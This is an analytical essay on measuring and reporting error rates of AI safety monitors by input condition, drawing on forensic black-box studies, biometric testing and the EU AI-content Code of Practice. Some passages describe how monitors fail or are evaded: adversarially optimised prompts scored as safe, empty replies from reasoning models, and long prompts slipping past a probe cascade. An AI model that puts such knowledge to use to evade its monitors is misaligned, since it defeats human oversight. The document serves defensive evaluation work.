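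A shift detector checks for any change in a classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four classifiers that read prompts. The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest difference, at any possible score, between the shares of the two sets that fall at or below that score. The detector raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold, which Leong chose by running the detector on streams without a shift.

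Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. Leong ran 800 combinations of classifier, type of shift, window length and random seed. In 694 of them (86.8%), the detector raised its first alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching control stream of harmless prompts. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the shift. The other 106 combinations failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the control stream, and not because the detector missed the shift entirely.

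The false-alarm rate per control stream of 500 prompts was 2.0% for one classifier, 3.0% and 8.0% for two others, and 9.5% for the fourth. A service with 10,000 prompts a day has 20 times as many, so a rate of 9.5% would mean about two false alarms a day. The real rate could be higher, because every control stream contained the same 500 prompts, and Leong had also used them to set the thresholds.

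The artificial streams made the task easier because they switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which a good classifier should score very differently. An alarm could therefore mean that the classifier was working well, so Leong describes the result as detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. Real changes may affect only a small part of the traffic. In a simulation with one classifier, the detector caught the change in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4%, but needed about 930 prompts.

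Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and longer conversations, and this raised the false-alarm rate of the one classifier tested from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator should therefore set the alarm threshold on representative traffic and run the detector within each condition that has enough data. If only the proportions of the conditions have changed, the measured error rates may still apply, and the operator can reweight them to the new mix. If the scores have changed within a condition, the operator should label a new sample from it.

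Prompted monitors can also fail by returning empty replies, which an operator can count. A reasoning model writes hidden intermediate text before it answers, and if it reaches its token limit first, it returns nothing. Leong found that software may then record a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, three reasoning models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. For OpenAI's o3, half of the harmless prompts received a valid score at a limit of about 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an added attack string needed a limit of about 117 to reach the same rate. At a limit of 80, o3 would score most of the harmless prompts and fewer than half of the attacks. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of harmful content and length, but either way the operator should log empty replies as failures and count them by condition.

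Monitor failures are hardest to notice when harmful items receive scores typical of harmless ones. Leong streamed 22 prompts with endings that an attacker's program had optimised to make the classifier DeBERTa score them as safe. The shift detector missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Detection was already difficult with so few prompts, and most of DeBERTa's scores also looked normal. In a related test, a second monitor, Llama Guard, flagged 37 of 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe. An operator who runs two monitors should therefore label a sample of the items on which they disagree, and continue random audits to look for attacks that both miss.

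## Reporting practice in forensic science, biometrics and AI

Forensic examiners do much the same job as a monitor. They compare a smudged fingerprint with a suspect's print, or two fired bullets with each other, and decide whether both came from the same source. American judges often want to know "the error rate" of such a method. In 2017 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) said that no single number could describe the error rate of fingerprint comparison, and that researchers could at best give broad rates for comparisons of a given difficulty.

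OSAC, a group of committees at NIST that helps develop standards for American forensic laboratories, cites that answer with approval in *Human Factors in Validation and Performance Testing of Forensic Science* (2020). It advises that a method can be highly accurate on good specimens and much less accurate on marginal ones, the forensic counterpart of the spectrum effect in medicine.

### Black-box studies

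In a black-box study, researchers give examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, and record the answers without asking how the examiners reached them. Matching two samples from different sources is a false inclusion, which corresponds to a monitor's false positive. Ruling out a true match is a false exclusion, which corresponds to a miss.

*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) reanalysed two large studies, one of fingerprints (Ulery and colleagues, 2011) and one of bullets (Monson and colleagues, 2023).

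| | Fingerprints | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 169 | 173 |
| Different comparisons available | 744 | 228 |
| Share of these with the same source | 70% | 17% |
| Comparisons per examiner | about 100 | mostly 15 or 30 |
| Answers in total | 17,121 | 4,320 |
| No conclusion, same source | 63% | 22% |
| No conclusion, different sources | 29% | 66% |

The last two rows show how often examiners declined to decide, counting every answer that was neither a match nor an exclusion. Fingerprint examiners did this mostly on true matches, and firearms examiners mostly on bullets from different guns.

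Luby and Kadane divide the results by true source and not by print quality, but their figures still show how much the results depend on the print. For same-source fingerprints, the rate at which examiners reached no conclusion had a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points across prints (a variance of 0.15), but only about 10 points across examiners. On many prints, either every examiner reached a conclusion or none did, so few prints had a rate close to the 63% average.

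Print quality also differed between the same-source and different-source comparisons in the fingerprint study. Examiners could declare a crime-scene print to be of "no value" before seeing the print to compare it with. They did so in about 29% of same-source presentations and 10% of different-source presentations, as calculated from the published rates. Whether the two prints shared a source can't have influenced this judgement, so the same-source comparisons must have included a higher proportion of poor prints. This may explain part of the difference between the two error rates. Detector studies have the same defect when their real and fake files have different compression histories.

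### Are inconclusive answers errors?

The published error rates of both studies count an inconclusive answer as if it were correct. It goes into the denominator and never into the numerator, so an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have an error rate of zero. Some researchers, including Arkes and Koehler, would leave such answers out of the calculation. Others, including Dror and Scurich, regard them as potential errors. The choice has an enormous effect:

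| | Inconclusive counted as correct | Left out | Counted as an error | "Failure rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, different sources | 0.1% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Fingerprints, same source | 7.5% | 14.2% | 54.8% | 10.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.6% | 4.6% | 25.5% | 11.6% |

The bullet rows cover only examiners who ruled out at least one match based on fine marks. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid this unless the examiner has access to the gun. Examiners who follow such a policy can't give the right answer on bullets from different guns of the same model, so leaving out their inconclusive answers produces a false-positive rate of 100%.

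The last column is Luby and Kadane's own proposal. They start from the idea that an inconclusive answer may reflect either the examiner or the item. Suppose that eight examiners each judge four items and a quarter of all the answers are inconclusive. If two examiners gave all of those answers, the examiners are the likely cause. If all eight gave up on the same item, the item is. Luby and Kadane express this as a ratio:

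share due to examiners = examiner variance/(examiner variance + item variance)

where the variances are those of the inconclusive rates across examiners and across items. The share is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. They count that share of the inconclusive answers as failures and add it to the ordinary errors.

For same-source bullets, the raw ratio is 53%. But each examiner judged only about eight same-source pairs, and with so few, luck alone makes their rates differ. By a rough calculation, subtracting the sampling variance, as in the partial-pooling example, brings the share down to about a third. Luby and Kadane deal with the problem through a model in which the chance that examiner i reaches a conclusion on item j is

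1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ + ζⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the examiner's tendency to reach conclusions and ζⱼ is the item's tendency to permit them. This gives 37% for the same-source bullets and 87% for bullets from different guns. For fingerprints the shares are 7% and 20%.

I would not use the failure rate as a headline figure. Luby and Kadane intend it to protect against the effects of study design, but it depends heavily on which items the designers chose. With an examiner variance of 0.01 and an item variance of 0.15, as for the same-source fingerprints, about 6% of the inconclusive answers count against the examiners. If the designers had picked prints of more even quality, with an item variance of 0.01, the share would be 50%, even though the examiners differed just as much. The method is also unstable where nearly everyone agrees. Among the firearms examiners who never ruled out a match on fine marks,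 almost every answer on bullets from different guns was inconclusive. The failure rate for that group is 26% with the raw variances and 99.5% with the model.

Luby and Kadane also argue that an error rate of one in a thousand is implausible for any human judgement, and mention error rates of 2% to 4% in diagnostic radiology. That comparison is weak because the tasks differ and examiners who can decline hard cases should make few errors on the rest. But the one-in-a-thousand figure leaves out how many cases the examiners declined. Of all the same-source fingerprint presentations, including those of "no value", only about 32% ended in a correct identification.

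Inconclusive answers may be evidence of whether two items match. In the fingerprint study they were 2.2 times as likely on true matches as on non-matches, and in the bullet study only a third as likely. Prosecutors may present an inconclusive result as evidence of guilt, according to work that Luby and Kadane cite, but in the bullet study such a result was evidence that the bullets came from different guns. These ratios would change with other items, and a court should not apply them to a particular case, but they are a good reason to report inconclusive answers separately for true matches and non-matches.

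OSAC recommends a format that makes the dispute much less important, in which researchers report the count of every possible answer and calculate the error rate with three denominators. In its hypothetical example, examiners receive 1,000 same-source pairs. They declare 300 to be of no value, call 300 inconclusive, wrongly exclude 40 and correctly match 360. The false-exclusion rate is then 4% of all presentations, 5.7% of the comparisons examiners made, and 10% of their definite conclusions. A reader who disagrees with any of these rates can calculate another from the counts. Evaluators could use the same format for an AI monitor that sometimes returns no verdict, with a row of counts for each input condition.

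### Choosing the specimens

OSAC advises researchers to choose specimens that suit the purpose of the study. A study of casework in general should include the full range of difficulty that laboratories see, in roughly the same proportions. A study of one class, such as poor fingerprints, may keep to that class but should still cover the range within it. Where a discipline has a measure of difficulty, researchers should grade the specimens with it and include enough at every level to estimate an error rate there. They should also disclose how they selected the specimens. The error rate from a deliberately hard test is a poor guide to the rate on easy cases, and vice versa.

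Researchers usually have to make the specimens themselves, because nobody can be certain of the true source of evidence from a real case. Agreement between examiners is no substitute for knowing the true source, because several examiners can agree on the wrong answer, just as two monitors can miss the same text.

The way researchers present specimens can also reveal the answers. If examiners know that five of ten specimens are of type A and can recognise those five, they can classify the other five without looking at them. OSAC therefore prefers to present pairs one at a time, to vary the share of true matches between participants, and to tell participants that it varies. An evaluator who puts a batch of messages into one prompt for a language-model monitor should take the same precautions.

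Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 firearms studies and found that none had calculated in advance how many examiners, guns and cartridges it needed, or given evidence that its samples were representative of casework. The bullets that Luby and Kadane reanalysed, for example, came from three types of firearm and a single brand of ammunition. Cuellar and colleagues recommend that researchers first establish which firearms and ammunition criminals use and then sample from those. Evaluators of AI monitors rarely have a comparable list of the inputs a monitor receives in use, although an operator's logs could supply one for length, language and file format.

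The confidence intervals have a related problem. In most of the studies, several examiners judge each gun and each examiner judges several guns, so answers can be correlated in two ways at once. With E examiners who all judge the same G guns, the variance of the estimated error rate is approximately

(variance between examiners)/E + (variance between guns)/G + (remaining variance)/(E × G)

Adding examiners does not reduce the middle term. If the true error rate varied between guns with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a study with ten guns would have a standard error of at least 0.6 points, even with a thousand examiners. The same formula applies when an evaluator runs many monitors on a few templates.

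Missing answers are harder to correct. Some examiners enrol and then return nothing, and others skip comparisons. Most of the 28 studies had such gaps, and Cuellar and colleagues found that researchers had not handled them with suitable statistical methods. Suppose a study assigns 1,000 comparisons of different sources, gets 700 answers and finds seven errors, a rate of 1%. If examiners would have been wrong on 5% of the 300 comparisons they skipped, the rate across all 1,000 is 2.2%. The data can't rule this out, and examiners may well skip the hard comparisons. Monitors also leave gaps when a request times out or a file fails to load, and a table should count them.

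Cuellar and colleagues conclude from these flaws that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown, and that all the studies are invalid as proof of the method. I think they are right that the studies can't establish that errors are rare across casework, but this isn't a reason to ignore the studies. An error in an unrepresentative study still shows that the method can fail in the condition tested, though the study can't show that the method is reliable in conditions it left out.

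### The Justice Department's reply

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) set six criteria for black-box studies. Samples had to be numerous and match the quality of evidence in real cases. Examiners could not know the correct answers. Researchers had to fix the analysis in advance, have no stake in the outcome and release their data, and separate groups had to reach similar results. PCAST said the chance of a coincidental match between clean, fully scanned prints is irrelevant to a method that examiners use on distorted, partial prints. It accepted three of more than 2,000 papers as properly designed, two on fingerprints and one on firearms.

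In a published reply, the US Department of Justice rejects three of PCAST's claims: that comparing patterns is a form of measurement science, that a study must meet all six criteria to count, and that only black-box studies can establish error rates. Against the first, it argues that examiners compare features by eye and express their conclusions in words, not magnitudes. That may affect the discipline's standing in court, but it matters little for error rates, because researchers can count wrong answers whether examiners express them in words or in numbers.

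The argument about the six criteria is stronger. The Department accepts that no single criterion is controversial, but objects that PCAST cited no authority for making all six compulsory. The medical guidance that PCAST relied on is expressly non-binding, and ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, calls for validation "as extensive as is necessary" for the intended use. The Department also cites the AAAS, which preferred to judge the literature as a whole because studies with different weaknesses can support each other.

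Combining studies works only if their weaknesses differ. Ten studies of clean prints, however varied in design, don't show how often examiners make errors on smudged ones. Cuellar and colleagues make the same objection to combining firearms studies that share their flaws. A laboratory that is free to choose its study design must still test the conditions it works in. ISO 17025, as the Department quotes it, requires performance figures to be relevant to the customer's needs. For a customer with a smudged print, that seems to mean an error rate for smudged prints.

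The Department agrees that every method has an error rate above zero. It asks whether anyone can determine these rates accurately, and to whom they apply. An examiner who did not take part in a study may be better or worse than those who did. This is less of a problem for AI monitors, because a company can test the exact program and threshold it uses, if it retests after each update.

### Examiners who know about the test

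People may also behave differently in a study than in their ordinary work. Undark's 2026 magazine report *Rifling Through the Evidence* describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center has slipped mock evidence into ordinary casework since 2015. Examiners know about the practice but not which items are tests. Anyone who spots a test item receives a gift card, and anyone who mistakes a real case for a test pays the director a dollar.

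Examiners sometimes recognise a test item. In a 2025 paper, Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's director, reported that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they did. They also noted that firearms examiners in a survey described about 20% of their casework as inconclusive, while the share in open studies has exceeded 50%. If examiners avoid difficult decisions when they know they are being tested, published error rates will be too low.

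The evidence for this is limited. Only three of 11 examiners recognised test items. Other forensic researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal's editor told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation after receiving complaints. Another possible explanation is that examiners probably recognise a mock item because something about it is odd, and an odd item may be harder to judge. The comparison between the survey and the open studies has a similar weakness, because the studies may contain harder items than casework does. Luby and Kadane point out that the effect could even be in the opposite direction, since a mistake in a study harms no defendant.

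Blind testing is still useful for monitors. An ordinary classifier doesn't change its own threshold during a test, but its developer can, and may also know which benchmark the evaluator will use. A company can insert labelled items into live traffic without telling the team that maintains the monitor. This measures the system as it really runs, including its time limits and file conversions.

### Face recognition by type of image

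Biometric testers have long reported error rates by image type. NIST's tests of face recognition software measure false matches, where the software accepts two different people as one, and false non-matches, where it fails to recognise the same person in two pictures. The tests use separate collections of images, including visa photographs, police mugshots and pictures from border crossings. For each collection, NIST sets the threshold that keeps false matches to a stated level and then reports the rate of false non-matches. Because the false match rate is held level, a buyer can see how much poorer pictures increase false non-matches. If the threshold differs between collections, though, the rates do not apply to an airport that uses one threshold for all images.

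NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects instead used one threshold for everyone. For many programs, false matches were between 10 and more than 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others. False non-matches usually differed by less than a factor of three, and good photographs reduced both their number and the differences between groups. The programs are now out of date, but the results show why a report needs both error rates. Better cameras would have removed much of the difference in false non-matches but left most of the larger difference in false matches.

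### The EU Code of Practice

European Union rules on AI-generated content have begun to require error rates for different kinds of content. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce with marks that software can detect. Deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems, must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission gives 2 August 2026 as the date these duties take effect. From that date, people must also be told when they are dealing with an interactive system such as a chatbot, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*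 (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to meet these legal duties, but signing it is voluntary. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on its measures to show that they comply, while others have to persuade the national authorities that their own measures are adequate.

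*Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm PLMJ, says that detection tools must show low error rates on varied samples and maintain their performance after screenshots, resizing and rotation. The text of the Code confirms this. Under Measure 3.2, signatories test accuracy on unaltered content and then establish how it varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. The test samples must include content other than the signatory's own marked output and, as far as possible, exclude content the signatory used in development.

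Measure 3.3 extends the test, with the same metrics, to content altered in three ways. The first kind of alteration leaves everything in position, such as noise, compression, screenshots and word replacement. The second moves or reshapes parts of the content, such as cropping, rotation, pitch changes and paraphrase. The third takes the content out of digital form and back again, by printing and scanning it or by playing a recording aloud and re-recording it. This is a better range than most published experiments cover. The third kind matters because, in the study described earlier, artificial noise did not reproduce the effect of re-recorded speech. Signatories must also test the marks against deliberate attacks.

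PLMJ's summary could still mislead a reader who takes "detection tools" to mean detectors of AI-written text in general. The Code's requirements concern marks that providers put in their own output, such as watermarks and signed metadata (information about the output's origin stored in the file). Tools like Binoculars, which look for signs of machine authorship in unmarked text, do what the Code calls forensic detection. Forensic detection is optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough. A company that sells detectors but no generative system may sign the Code.

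Measure 3.2 requires accuracy measurements to be "performed and reported" on content of varying length and kind. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "test and report" using internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Neither measure names the public as the recipient, and signatories do not have to publish an error rate for each alteration. Market surveillance authorities can ask for a signatory's compliance documents and for access to its detection tools, with protection for trade secrets. The documents need only describe the signatory's measures at a high level.

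The Code has other gaps of the kind raised in the forensic disputes. It sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of samples, and it does not require confidence intervals. Its glossary defines the error rate as the probability of wrongly classifying content as AI-generated, which, read literally, covers only false positives. Misses are presumably included, since signatories must also test their own marked content, but an authority should ask for both rates.

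Signatories may also judge their marks together instead of one technique at a time. Suppose a provider tests a set of marked images, half untouched and half screenshots. The metadata identifies every untouched image. Screenshots lose the metadata, but the watermark survives in 80% of them. The combined detection rate is 90%, but the rate for screenshots is 80%. Measure 3.3 does not stop a provider from recording only the combined rate. Measure 2.3 helps a little by requiring detection tools to indicate, where feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else.

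Under the European Commission's Code, the watermarking rules for text depend on its length. Very short text needs no watermark. Plain text of more than 200 tokens needs one, although the drafters concede that the watermark may be less reliable in such text than in very long text. Providers may therefore restrict the detection tool for plain text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and authorities. This limits the harm from unreliable results, but telling those experts how often the tool errs at 200, 500 and 2,000 tokens would be more useful.

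Signatories to the Code must give independent researchers, fact-checkers and civil society groups free access to their detection tools, with no limit on the number of requests. A researcher may therefore be able to take a few thousand marked images and as many unmarked ones, apply each alteration at increasing strengths, and publish the table that the Code doesn't require.

### Other monitors

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring providers to report accuracy by condition, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many biometric ones. Once it applies, providers will have to state in the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, what accuracy to expect and which known or foreseeable circumstances may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for particular persons or groups. The article doesn't prescribe a format, and a warning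 that "poor image quality may reduce accuracy" would be much less informative to a deployer than a table of error rates by condition.

The Code of Practice does not cover monitors that look for harmful requests or answers, but developers can still publish detailed results for them, as Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did for their cyber-misuse probes. For forensic testing, OSAC advises involving people with no stake in the result, whereas Google DeepMind chose the test sets and ran the tests itself. The published rates are also for candidate probes on prepared prompts, and a customer of the finished product would need the rates for the monitor that Google runs.

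## From error rates to a decision to rely on the monitor

An operator who receives a flag has to decide whether to block the item, send it to a reviewer or let it pass. That decision depends on the flag's precision, which the operator can calculate from the error rates and the base rate for the item's input condition.

The hypothetical monitor from the first worked example has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 5% on clean inputs, and rates of 12% and 60% on degraded ones. Suppose that it checks 100,000 items in each condition and that 1% of the items are bad in both:

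| | Clean inputs | Degraded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items flagged | 950 | 400 |
| Harmless items flagged | 495 | 11,880 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | **66%** | **3%** |
| Bad items not flagged | 50 | 600 |
| Harmless items not flagged | 98,505 | 87,120 |
| **Share of unflagged items that are bad** | **0.05%** | **0.68%** |

At base rate b, the precision (the share of flags that are right) is

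precision = b × detection rate/(b × detection rate + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

which gives 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.00495), or 66%, on clean inputs and 0.004/(0.004 + 0.1188), or 3%, on degraded ones.

The absence of a flag is also weaker evidence on degraded inputs. It lowers the chance that an item is bad from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000 on clean inputs, but only to about 1 in 146 on degraded ones. An operator who treats unflagged degraded items as cleared is therefore hardly better off than one with no monitor.

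If a tenth of the traffic is degraded, the pooled precision is 35%, which is not the precision in either condition. Nearly half of all flags come from the degraded traffic, and almost all of those flags are wrong.

The base rate may also differ between conditions. In the odds form of the same formula, a flag multiplies the odds that an item is bad by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is 190 on clean inputs and 3.3 on degraded ones. If people degrade files to evade the monitor, the base rate among degraded files might be 10%, which would raise the precision there to 27%. That base rate would have to be about 37% for a flag on a degraded file to be as likely to be correct as a flag on a clean file at a base rate of 1%.

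### When to act on a flag

Whether 66% is high enough depends on the costs. Let C be the cost of acting on a harmless item, such as blocking a customer's legitimate message, and L the loss that the operator prevents by acting on a bad one. If a flag is right with probability p, acting on it lowers the expected cost when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when

p > C/(C + L)

If L is ten times C, the operator should act on any flag that is more than 9% likely to be right, which means blocking flagged clean items but not flagged degraded ones. The same advice holds whenever L is between about 0.5 and 30 times C, so the operator needs only a rough estimate of the ratio.

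Some operators weight missed attacks and false alarms far more unequally. Kramár and colleagues used weights under which one missed attack can count as much as 1,000 false alarms. At that ratio, a flag is worth acting on if it is more than 0.1% likely to be right. That threshold may be sensible if acting means a further check, but it would be hard to defend if acting meant closing a user's account.

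A review usually costs much less than a wrong block, so it needs weaker evidence. Suppose that a review costs $1 and prevents a loss of $100 whenever the item is bad. Reviewing a flagged degraded item then prevents an expected loss of $3.26, which is more than the review costs. Reviewing an unflagged degraded item prevents an expected loss of only $0.68. If the loss were $200, reviewing an unflagged degraded item would prevent an expected loss of $1.37, and the operator should review every degraded item. The monitor would then be useless on degraded inputs, because its verdict would not change what happens to them. This calculation assumes that reviewers are always right. Each review would be worth less if they were less reliable.

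### Options for a weak condition

The easiest remedy is to change the threshold for degraded inputs, but this works only if the scores still separate bad items from harmless ones. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with equal spread, the hypothetical monitor's error rates imply that the mean scores of bad and harmless items are 4.2 standard deviations apart on clean inputs and 0.9 apart on degraded ones. Raising the threshold for degraded inputs until the false-positive rate returned to 0.5% would cut the detection rate from 40% to about 5%, and even then only 9% of flagged items would be bad. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of the bad items would flag about 77% of the harmless ones.

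A second monitor can add information. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe decides alone when its score is very high or very low, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, although the error bars are wide. One version of the cascade did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

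That design sends a prompt to the second monitor, Flash, only when the first monitor's score is inconclusive. A probe that averages over a very long prompt may give an attack such a low score that the cascade clears it without sending it to Flash. An operator who knows about this weakness can send all long prompts to Flash regardless of score, but these prompts take the most compute to process.

The operator can also require both monitors to agree before acting. Suppose a second monitor detects 80% of degraded bad items and flags 2% of degraded harmless ones. If the two monitors err independently, they would jointly flag 32% of the bad items and 0.24% of the harmless ones, and precision would rise from 3% to 57%. But monitors tend to err on the same items. If the second monitor flagged 10% of the harmless items that the first had flagged, precision would be only 21%. The operator should therefore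 measure the combination's error rates in that condition, because they can't be calculated from each monitor's separate results.

Human reviewers are a natural fallback, but an AI verdict can influence them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested AI assistance on 122 items where the model had low confidence. The better form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and participants adopted the wrong suggestion 61% of the time. If 97% of flags in a condition are wrong, reviewers should probably judge each item before they see the verdict.

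Sometimes the operator can ask for a better copy, such as the original recording or a longer sample of someone's writing. A flag on a clean copy would be 66% likely to be right instead of 3%. The new copy has to contain the lost information, though. Resaving a heavily compressed image at high quality changes the file's settings but does not restore what the compression removed. Honest senders can lose their originals, so not supplying one is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

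### Withholding verdicts

The remaining option is to abstain. *How Short Is Too Short?* gives a rule for when a detector of AI-written text should abstain on a whole length bin. For each bin, Janga and Zhan set a threshold from human texts, as described earlier, then run the detector on a separate validation set of machine texts and calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate. If the upper end of the interval is below a chosen floor, the system returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in the bin.

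The decision to abstain uses nothing from the text being examined, so the guarantee on false positives still holds in the remaining bins. Withholding verdicts on texts with borderline scores would not preserve the guarantee, because it would change which human texts receive a verdict.

The results for the two longest lengths were as follows, with a target false-positive rate of 5%:

| Detector | Upper bound at 100 tokens | Upper bound at 200 tokens | Bins released at a 30% floor | At a 50% floor | At an 80% floor |
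|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 23.1% | 36.1% | 200 tokens | none | none |
| Log-rank | 23.6% | 37.2% | 200 tokens | none | none |
| Binoculars | 29.4% | 60.2% | 200 tokens | 200 tokens | none |

The upper bounds at 10 to 50 tokens were even lower. A school that required a detector to catch at least 80% of machine-written texts would get no verdicts from these detectors at any length up to 200 tokens. If it lowered the requirement to 50%, it would get verdicts only from Binoculars, and only at 200 tokens.

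Using the upper bound favours release, because the system withholds a bin only when there is convincing evidence that detection is below the floor. The less data there is, the higher the bound. A detector that catches three of ten validation texts has an upper bound of 65%, so the rule would release that bin if the floor were 50%.

The hypothetical monitor caught 40 of the 100 bad items in the degraded condition of its test, and the exact interval runs from 30.3% to 50.3%. With a floor of 50%, the rule would narrowly release the degraded condition, because the upper bound is just above the floor. If the monitor had caught 160 of 400 such items, the observed rate would be the same, but the upper bound would be about 45% and the rule would withhold the condition.

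A rule based on the lower bound would release a condition only when the data show that detection is above the floor. In both of these tests, it would withhold degraded inputs and still release clean ones, even at a floor of 80%. When the floor lies inside the interval, the data are inconclusive, and the evaluator should collect more. Until then, the lower bound is the safer default. Schirmer and colleagues also use an upper bound, but on the false-alarm rate, where it is the cautious choice because a higher rate is worse.

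In the experiment by Janga and Zhan, the choice of bound would have made no difference at these three floors. The validation sets were large, with roughly 4,100 machine texts at 200 tokens. At that length, the lower bound would have been about 57% for Binoculars and 33% to 34% for the other two detectors. These calculations treat the texts as independent, but each source document supplied four machine texts. In the extreme case where the detector always gave the same verdict on all four, the upper bound for Binoculars at 100 tokens would rise from 29.4% to just above 30%. The rule would then release that bin at a 30% floor, even though less information should not lead to more verdicts.

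Meeting a detection floor also doesn't show that a monitor's flags are reliable. At 200 tokens, Binoculars passes the 50% floor with a detection rate of 59%. At a 5% false-positive rate, only 11% of its flags would be correct if 1% of the texts were machine-written, compared with 84% if 30% were. Janga and Zhan recommend against making decisions about an individual based on a short-text detector alone.

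The floor can also exclude a monitor whose flags are good evidence. A monitor that catches 20% of bad items and flags 0.01% of harmless ones fails a 30% floor, yet at a base rate of 1%, 95% of its flags are right. It makes more sense to judge the two verdicts separately and let such a monitor return "flagged" or "no verdict", but never "cleared". As with forensic examiners' inconclusive answers, "no verdict" can look neutral and still affect the outcome.

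### How people use information about failures

All these rules assume that people act sensibly on the information. Most experiments on this are about general AI advice, not monitors, but several gave participants something close to a per-condition error rate.

This line of work begins with *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023). They assigned 225 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each participant judged 30 items with no AI, with a simulated AI, or with the same AI plus warnings about two kinds of item on which it did badly. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, 40% of the five items of one weak kind and 20% of the five of the other. In the hotel review task, the two weak kinds were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each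 warning appeared alongside an item of the weak kind and gave the AI's accuracy for that kind.

Participants who saw the warnings were significantly more accurate than those without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where unassisted people were already about 90% accurate. AI without warnings did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. These results are limited evidence for the warnings, because the direct comparison between AI with and without them was not significant either, with only about 25 people in each group.

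The results varied by item. On one pair of woodpecker species, people with the AI alone did worse than people with no AI, and the warning removed this harm. On reviews, the gain came from the items without warnings, where participants followed the AI more. Participants could also have gained on the items with warnings by reversing the AI's answer. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Participants apparently did not infer this from the accuracy figure alone. The warnings did not significantly change how much participants said they trusted the AI, so asking users about trust would not have detected these effects.

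In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared a per-condition figure with other kinds of information. Their 272 participants judged whether people in Californian census data earned more than $80,000. A decision tree divided the data into groups according to where the AI tended to be wrong, and one set of participants saw the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals" beside each of its suggestions.

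| Information shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI suggestion | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and the AI's overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |
| Suggestion and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The per-condition figure had a 1.9-point advantage over the overall figure, about one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance. Anyone who always accepted the AI's suggestion would have scored 80%, so even in the best groups, people's own judgment added little.

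The experiment did show that people respond to such figures. Behzad and colleagues selected the AI's wrong suggestions so that half came with a low accuracy or confidence figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Participants followed the suggestions with low figures less often, and those with high figures more often, than people who saw only the suggestions. A wrong number in the table is therefore worse than no number, which is a good reason to print intervals and leave untested conditions blank. The experiment measured following as agreement with the AI, which overstates the AI's influence because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matched the advice.

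People also have to recognise which condition they are in. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) taught 20 people the strengths and weaknesses of a language model and asked them, before and after, whether they would use it for each of 20 questions. Eighteen got better at deciding when to use it. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions and found that people's final answers were no more accurate. The two results are compatible, since knowing that the model will fail doesn't help someone who can't answer the question either.

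The improvement varied by subject. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because participants applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Stringham and colleagues had no control group, showed participants the same questions twice, and recruited them from doctoral students and their friends, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The errors still suggest that where software can detect the input condition, it should show the user only the row that applies.

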